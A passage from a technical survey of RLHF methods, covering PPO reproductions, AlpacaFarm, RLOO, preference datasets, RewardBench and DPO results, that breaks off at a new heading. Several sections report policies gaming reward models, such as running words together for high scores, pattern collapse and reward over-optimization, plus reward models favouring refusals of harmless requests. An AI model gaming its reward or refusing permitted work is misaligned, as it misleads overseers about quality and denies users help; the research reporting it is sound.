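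The evidence for these details is mostly indirect. The complete set worked, and there is a clear reason for each detail, but the team tested only one PPO detail by turning it on and off. That detail was reward whitening, an optional rescaling of the rewards in each batch. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, though summaries of equal length did about as well with it as without.

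The reproduction showed the same scaling behavior as OpenAI's work, with larger models doing better at all three stages. Their SFT summaries overlapped more with the human-written ones, their reward models were more accurate, and their PPO summaries won more often. With GPT-3.5 judging in place of human labelers, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones almost 80% of the time. Both larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

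| Base model | Reward model's accuracy on human labels | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

PPO also made the summaries longer, and GPT-3.5 favored longer ones, but PPO still beat SFT among summaries of similar length. Two of the four runs at the smallest model size failed. They got higher rewards than the successful runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. These policies had learned to run words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme", which the reward model scored highly.

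### Keeping training stable

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from Fudan University and ByteDance, describes the same kind of failure in 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with PPO and calls it pattern collapse. The policy found phrasings that earned unusually high scores and used them everywhere. The reward rose and the training loss settled, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The problem did show up in longer answers, greater certainty in the policy's wording, and a rising KL divergence from the SFT model.

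Zheng and colleagues then tried the usual remedies one at a time. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation made no difference. Cutting off extreme rewards or advantages helped for a while, but the measurements kept drifting upward, and the team expected longer runs to collapse. Only a per-token KL penalty or a bonus for varied wording kept training stable for long, and the bonus was very sensitive to its settings. Anthropic had used a KL weight of 0.001 and found that it had little effect, whereas the Fudan team used 0.05 and considered the penalty critical.

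The experiments partly contradict the N+ team's advice on the value model. Starting it from the SFT model worked about as well as starting it from the reward model. Training the value model alone for a while before updating the policy helped more. The policy's starting point mattered far more, because PPO without prior supervised fine-tuning badly damaged the model's command of language.

The group combined the settings that worked into a version called PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps, and released its code and reward models. On English prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%; the rest were ties. On ordinary requests, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% to 30%. The model still lost to ChatGPT more often than it won on harmful prompts, though training cut its losses from 45% to 24%. Zheng and colleagues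 acknowledged that they had prioritized stability over the best final result.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated labelers

PPO is expensive, so researchers had reason to ask whether simpler methods would work as well, especially since text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without reinforcement learning, already worked well. A fair comparison needs new preference labels and a new evaluation for every method, which is expensive with human judges. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judges with language models.

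The Stanford team divided the Alpaca instructions into 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for preference labels, 20,000 for methods such as PPO that generate their own answers, and 2,000 for tuning. The simulated labelers were 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts. The team reversed a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. For the final evaluation, the same labelers, without the random reversals, compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

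The simulated labelers agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65% of the time, while another crowd worker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. A thousand simulated labels cost $6 for training and $12 for evaluation, compared with $300 for human labels.

However, matching individual judgments was not enough to reproduce the results of training on human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people as often as the noisier simulation did, but it was far more consistent than people were. When the team trained on its labels, more optimization always seemed to help, and picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO. With human labels, win rates eventually fell as the reward rose, and PPO beat picking the best of 1,024. The noisier simulation reproduced both of these human-label results.

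To check the simulator, Dubois and colleagues spent $3,000 on human labels for the 10,000 preference instructions, retrained several of the methods on them and had people judge the results. All methods started from LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples:

| Method | Win rate, simulated labels and judges | Win rate, human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, chosen by the reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
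| Fine-tuning on such best answers (expert iteration) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without ready-made systems such as GPT-4. PPO had the highest human win rate of the trained methods, though direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no reward model, tied with it in the simulation. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised the base model's human win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%.

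PPO's gain came partly because both the crowd workers and the simulated labelers preferred long answers. PPO more than doubled the average answer length. Its human win rate was higher than ChatGPT's 52.9%, but the team had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. In a similar test without that instruction, ChatGPT scored 89% and the PPO model 44%. The study also covered only one base model and simple requests without follow-up questions.

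AlpacaFarm is a tool for choosing a training method, but its noisy labels are poorly suited to training a finished model. PPO on those labels had a win rate of 43% in human evaluation, no better than supervised fine-tuning. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, PPO reached 50%.

### REINFORCE and RLOO

AlpacaFarm supported the use of reinforcement learning but did not test whether PPO was necessary. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Cohere, argued in *Back to Basics* that it was not. They pointed out that PPO's safeguards suit models that start out behaving randomly, which one bad update can ruin. After SFT, a language model already gives most of the probability to a few sensible tokens at each point, so its updates are much less erratic.

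Their PPO experiments supported this. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Rewards were highest with $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the value model's predictions.

They therefore went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole answer as one action instead of crediting each token separately. If the answer's reward, including the KL penalty, is above a baseline, the update makes the whole answer more probable, and if it is below, less probable. The baseline can be as simple as the average reward so far. A refinement called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $k$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. The update follows the direction

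$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of answer $y_i$. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last one beats the average of the others by 4 and becomes more probable. The third equals the average of the others, so it contributes nothing, and the first two become less probable. Neither algorithm needs a value model, so three models in memory are enough. GRPO, now widely used to train models on problems with checkable answers, also compares several answers to one prompt.

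Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on OpenAI's summarization data and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpful and harmless behavior. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries or with the preferred answers in Anthropic's data:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogues, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogues, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
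| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The results show that the simpler methods work, but they probably overstate PPO's weakness. In the Llama experiment, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. On summaries, Huang and colleagues reached a win rate of almost 80% with PPO and the same base model, although their judge was GPT-3.5 and the figure is for their best model. RLOO also has to generate more answers per prompt. But it saves memory however well PPO is tuned, and Hugging Face added it to its public training library in 2024.

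### Public libraries

The TRL library dates from 2020. TRL and trlX, from the CarperAI group, let researchers run PPO on downloaded models without writing the algorithm themselves. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) combined all three InstructGPT stages in one pipeline and was designed for models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

Large models were still slow to train. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenRLHF* that generating answers took about 80% of the training time for a 7-billion-parameter model. TRL and DeepSpeed-Chat kept all four models on the same GPUs, which left little memory for generating many answers at once. OpenRLHF can place the models on separate GPUs and uses vLLM, a program built for fast text generation, to generate the answers. After each update, it copies the new weights to vLLM.

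Running PPO on 1,024 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter model and 32 GPUs took 75 minutes with OpenRLHF and 173 minutes with DeepSpeed-Chat. The OpenRLHF developers ran this comparison themselves, though they first fixed bugs in DeepSpeed-Chat and tuned its settings. They also built in many details that other groups had worked out, such as reading the reward only at the end token and starting the value model from the reward model, so users didn't have to make these choices themselves.

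By 2026, there were many more tools to choose from. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 frameworks for reinforcement learning with language models, including TRL, OpenRLHF and newer ones such as verl, NeMo RL, slime, SkyRL and AReaL. The survey also lists trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat but credits neither with features for managing reward computation or keeping agents' external environments running reliably. TRL and most of the newer frameworks have both. The comparison covers features, not how many people use each tool.

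Some newer systems also depart from the conditions under which Ahmadian and colleagues found PPO's clip unnecessary. In their experiments, the policy that wrote the answers was almost identical to the one in training. AReaL, however, keeps generating answers while the policy is being updated, so that GPUs do not sit idle waiting for the longest answers. Some of its training data therefore comes from an outdated version of the policy.

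*Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline* (Zhou, 2026), a tutorial released by O'Reilly in October 2026, teaches how to implement supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO.

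## Preference datasets and open reward models

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. OpenAI had not released the pairs it used for InstructGPT, so open groups had to find or make their own. They began with labels from crowdworkers and volunteers, and in 2023 many turned to labels from GPT-4, which were far cheaper. They also had to work out how to evaluate reward models.

### Pairs labeled by people

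The first large public preference dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models that offered two answers at every turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which counts as the rejected answer. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

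The helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict, since refusing a request is safe but rarely helpful. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both kinds learned both preferences.

Nvidia began its HelpSteer series in 2023 to get better labels from people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the third release, which has 40,476 samples labeled by more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. They could search the web but not use language models.

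Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three labels closest to each other. If these differed by more than 2, the team dropped the pair; otherwise, it rounded their average. For example, labels of −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3 become −2. This filtering partly explains the annotators' very high measured agreement (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

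Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The prompts are real requests and the votes cost little to collect, but voters need no expertise and follow no guidelines.

### UltraFeedback and labels from GPT-4

Anthropic had already used a language model's judgments in place of human labels about harm, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, extended such AI feedback to general requests:

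1. The team drew 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including ShareGPT and FLAN.
2. For each prompt, a program picked four of 17 models at random, from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.
3. The program gave each model an extra principle to follow, such as honesty, which made the answers more varied.
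4. GPT-4 read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written standard for every score and had to give its reasons.
5. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

Four answers to a prompt form up to six pairs, and the dataset contains 340,025 pairs. To test the labels, the team averaged each answer's four aspect scores, used the averages to train a reward model called UltraRM from Llama 2 13B, and compared its choices with human choices in four older datasets. UltraRM agreed with the human choices 66.8% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model tested on all four datasets. Adding human-labeled pairs to the training data raised agreement to 71.0%, though some of these pairs came from the same sources as three of the four test datasets.

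| Dataset | Year | Labeled by | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 2022 | Crowdworkers | 118,263 |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Volunteers | 17,966 |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 3–5 annotators per pair | 9,125 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 3–5 annotators per pair | 40,476 |

Price explains much of the shift to AI feedback. In Interconnects in January 2025, Lambert estimated that a human preference label cost $5 to $20 and an AI label less than one cent. At those prices, labeling all of UltraFeedback's pairs would cost $1.7 million to $6.8 million with human annotators and under $3,400 with a model. Meta had 1.4 million preference pairs for Llama 2, and Lambert estimated that model's full post-training cost at $10 million to $20 million.

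### Faults in the public data

Within months of UltraFeedback's release, engineers at Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, found a scoring error in the dataset. Some answers had high overall scores even though GPT-4's critiques described them as very poor. Anyone who used the overall scores to build preference pairs, including the developers of the chat model Zephyr, was therefore training on some pairs in which the worse answer was marked as better.

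Cui and colleagues had already noticed that the overall scores were less useful than the averaged aspect scores. On one set of human comparisons, a reward model trained on the overall scores was right 62.0% of the time, against 65.2% for one trained on the averages. They suggested that GPT-4 judged more consistently when it saw all four answers together, but the scoring error may also have contributed. The prompts also included the questions from TruthfulQA, a common benchmark, so a model trained on the original dataset has seen those questions before being tested on them.

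Using GPT-4 as the judge at all introduces other faults. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hired human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Most open recipes took their chosen answers from the strongest models available. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than the quality of the chosen answer. If so, a model could improve by learning from pairs in which neither answer is better than what it can already write.

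They first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the model imitated them. The team then used DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, with three headings in each chosen answer and two in each rejected one. The average jumped to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, because the model had learned to add headings rather than to write three. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original 5.9.

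The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Allen Institute's model before preference training. For the original Tülu 3 data, large models had written many of the answers, and scoring them with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one, with no judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

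| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best pairs from weak models worked as well as training on the original data. On the grade-school math test GSM8K, the Llama pairs raised accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the larger Llama model scored only 75.7%. The models are weak in their average scores, but not on every benchmark. On the harder MATH benchmark, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the Tülu model 31.2, so part of the gain may come from chosen answers that were better. Pairs from the 1.5B Qwen model, which was 11.4 points behind on average, also helped, but less.

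Geng and colleagues then built a preference dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen model sizes and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Two datasets, which paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model, made the student model worse. The team suspects that when both answers are much better than the student's own, training it to make the rejected one less likely suppresses good behavior.

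They also proved a version of the hypothesis for simple yes-or-no classifiers. Each classifier is a vector, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the true direction. Suppose two poor teachers are vectors of length 1, with components of 0.3 and 0.1 in that direction. Training on the pair moves the student along the first vector minus the second, which has a component of 0.2 in the true direction. The teachers' errors add noise, but when there are many dimensions, these errors rarely point the same way as the student's own, so a limited amount of training helps.

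*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute has since used such pairs in the full recipe for Olmo 3. The institute also made sure that the pool of answers that a judge scored included some from weak models, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Preference training brought problems that the research had not covered, such as models introducing themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

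### How RewardBench tests reward models

To build a reward model, developers usually take a chat model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Until 2024 they tested reward models on held-out parts of old preference datasets. Annotators disagree so often in these datasets that accuracy cannot rise above 60% to 70%.

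*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of which is better for a reason a person can check, such as a bug in the other. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the better answer scores higher, so random guessing gives 50%. The prompts cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score also includes results on older test sets, at half weight.

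RewardBench tested more than 80 reward models. Good ones were almost perfect on ordinary chat, but many failed on pairs in which the rejected answer was well written but addressed a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on chat but only 31.3% on one set of these pairs, where random guessing would score 50%.

Safety results revealed gaps in the developers' data. UltraRM ranked refusal above compliance for only 18% of dangerous requests. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which could serve as a reward model because it was trained with DPO, did so for 93%, but it also ranked refusal higher for most harmless requests that contained alarming words.

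RewardBench became the standard test, but its scores soon grew much less informative. By May 2025 the best models scored above 95%. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia listed accidental clues to the right answers, such as correct math answers appearing in a box while wrong ones follow the words "# Answer". More seriously, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after RLHF.

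### RewardBench 2 and later training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder by giving most prompts one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from WildChat users, so developers could not have trained on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The last column gives the scores of the best model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B:

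| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must do | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Notice invented facts and other errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Check rules such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Tell when to refuse and when to help | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Reject answers that miss the question | 98.4 |
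| Ties | 102 | Score equally correct answers about the same | 81.2 |

In the Ties domain, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the right answers. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might teach the policy to prefer "red" to "green" even though both are right.

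Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. In the first experiment, Tülu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The accuracy of the selected answers correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

RewardBench 2 scores were much weaker predictors of PPO results. The team trained the same Tülu model with 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well if their training background was similar to the policy's. When the reward model came from a different starting model, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, PPO often gave much worse results even if the reward model's score was high. Training the reward model on different prompts also hurt results.

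Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the top model itself. Their experiments used one policy of one size, so it is uncertain how far the lineage effect extends. The benchmark is a good guide for choosing among finished answers, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses it to test language models as judges.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and data cleaning

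Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Skywork AI, thought that poor data was holding open reward models back. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or used very similar training data. Several groups had tried new loss functions on one of these models, and none had beaten the original on average.

The team gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and cleaned them in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of labels with the help of search engines, code execution and language models. The team then trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labeled these after seeing related human-labeled examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about one million pairs.

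In the second stage, the team ran the best reward model on the remaining pairs. Where it disagreed with the existing label, language models chose the label. The team also filtered the pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. They kept 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, a 70-billion-parameter one. The starting model also mattered. A Qwen3 version of the same size, trained on the same pairs, averaged 79.3.

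Tests on an earlier version of the data supported the emphasis on cleaning. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve the first reward model, while adding cleaned ones did. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the discarded pairs and putting them back raised scores further, which showed that many of those pairs had been labeled backwards.

In a smaller comparison, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the reward model's score, and human filtering added 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had outside tools and guidelines for each pair improved it by 3.2.

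Mislabeled pairs probably do more harm in reward modeling than in delta learning, which would explain the apparent conflict between these results and those of Geng and colleagues. In delta learning, they treated the larger model's answer as the better one, and this worked as well as using GPT-4o's labels. Their method only needed the preferred answers to be better on average, and GPT-4o preferred a larger Qwen model's answer to a smaller one's about 80% of the time. A reward model has to rank individual answers that may differ by one wrong fact.

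### Over-optimization

If training optimizes a policy too far against a reward model, even an accurate one, the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off and then falls. The summaries without spaces between words in Huang and colleagues' work were an extreme case of this over-optimization.

Measuring reward model overoptimization takes more human judgments than anyone can afford to buy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

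They measured the distance $d$ that a policy had moved as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed one curve when the proxy picked the best of $n$ answers and another under PPO:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of optimization and $\beta$ is the strength of the later decline. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team derived this curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the result for 60,000.

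Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty only made PPO training settle earlier, much like stopping the run, and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance. This seems to conflict with the Fudan team's view that the penalty is critical, but their runs were unstable and may have benefited from stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that their result on the penalty could depend on their settings.

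Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw the same divergence with human labels. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one of the two. Both scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other by a growing margin.

How much more optimization does extra preference data allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ is no more than

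$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about any others. At best, then, a policy can pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The KL limit works in a similar way, because moving by $K$ is roughly like choosing the best of $e^K$ answers.

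To test this, they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gold score grew about as predicted. Over that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, growth with $\log M$ fitted about equally well, but the results clearly ruled out growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The experiments chose among or reweighted finished answers and used a model's choices as labels, so the result still needs testing with a policy in training and with human labels.

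Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates under DPO and related methods follow the curve Gao and colleagues found for PPO. Some developers now limit exposure to the problem instead. *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), puts preference training last of eight stages because the preference reward is the easiest to game.

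## Direct preference optimization and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces RLHF's reward model and PPO with one round of training on preference pairs, which is about as simple to run as supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method from the same objective that PPO maximizes. Within a year, DPO had become the usual method of preference training for open models.

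### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The RLHF objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, it can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

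The normalizer $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers. It makes the probabilities add up to 1 and does not depend on the policy $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The best policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.73 when $\beta = 1$ and more than 0.999 when $\beta = 0.1$.

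Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains can go straight into the loss normally used for a reward model, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$:

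$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big),\qquad h=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

An answer's log-ratio $h$ measures how far training has raised or lowered its probability, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If $h_w$ then rises to +0.5 and $h_l$ falls to −0.5, with $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1)$, or about 0.644. The chosen answer is now 1.65 times as probable as before, but the loss has fallen by only about 0.05. For the loss to fall to 0.31, the log-ratios would have to differ by 10.

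Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\beta(h_l - h_w))$. The weight is 0.475 for the pair above. It is close to 1 for a pair the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 for one it ranks correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

$\beta h$ acts as a reward, so developers can use a DPO-trained chat model as a reward model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model in memory, and the policy generates no answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

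The original procedure samples both answers in each pair from the SFT model, which also serves as the reference model. Most public datasets contain other models' answers. For these datasets, the team advised fine-tuning on the chosen answers first to bring the reference model closer to the data.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, October 2023) applied DPO to Mistral 7B, then the strongest open base model of its size. The Hugging Face team first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, using the highest-rated of each prompt's four answers as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, used a batch size of 32 and went through the data three times. The peak learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a fortieth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning.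 Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored 90.6% and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at math and code, and its developers had not trained it for safety.

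A smaller experiment, with one pass through the data at each step, separated the stages:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

Training on the best answers alone made the model worse, so the MT-Bench gain came from the comparison with rejected answers. The AlpacaEval gain over SFT is within the margin of error. Without SFT, the model never learned the chat format and kept printing turn markers after its answer. DPO overfitted quickly, and after one pass the model ranked almost all the training pairs correctly. More passes still improved its chat scores, as long as SFT had run for only one pass.

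Tunstall and colleagues did not know whether the method would work for much larger models. A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues used nearly the same settings on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters (*Camels in a Changing Climate*, 2023). They started from Tülu 2, a new SFT model trained on 326,154 examples, and again ran DPO on UltraFeedback for three passes. The largest run took about seven days on 512 TPU cores and was the first stable public demonstration of DPO at that size. TydiQA, in the last column, tests question answering in several languages.

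| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Average answer length | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 6.30 | 73.9% | 1,248 | 46.4 |
| With DPO | 6.27 | 85.1% | 1,437 | 44.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 6.70 | 78.9% | 1,034 | 53.2 |
| With DPO | 7.00 | 89.5% | 1,414 | 39.7 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 7.49 | 86.6% | 1,011 | 53.6 |
| With DPO | 7.89 | 95.1% | 1,414 | 35.8 |

The 70B model had the best MT-Bench score of any open model at the time. DPO hardly changed its knowledge and math scores, which went from 67.3 to 67.8 on MMLU and from 73.0 to 71.5 on grade-school math. The multilingual score fell sharply, which Ivison and colleagues attributed to the mostly English training data.

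### Longer answers and misled judges

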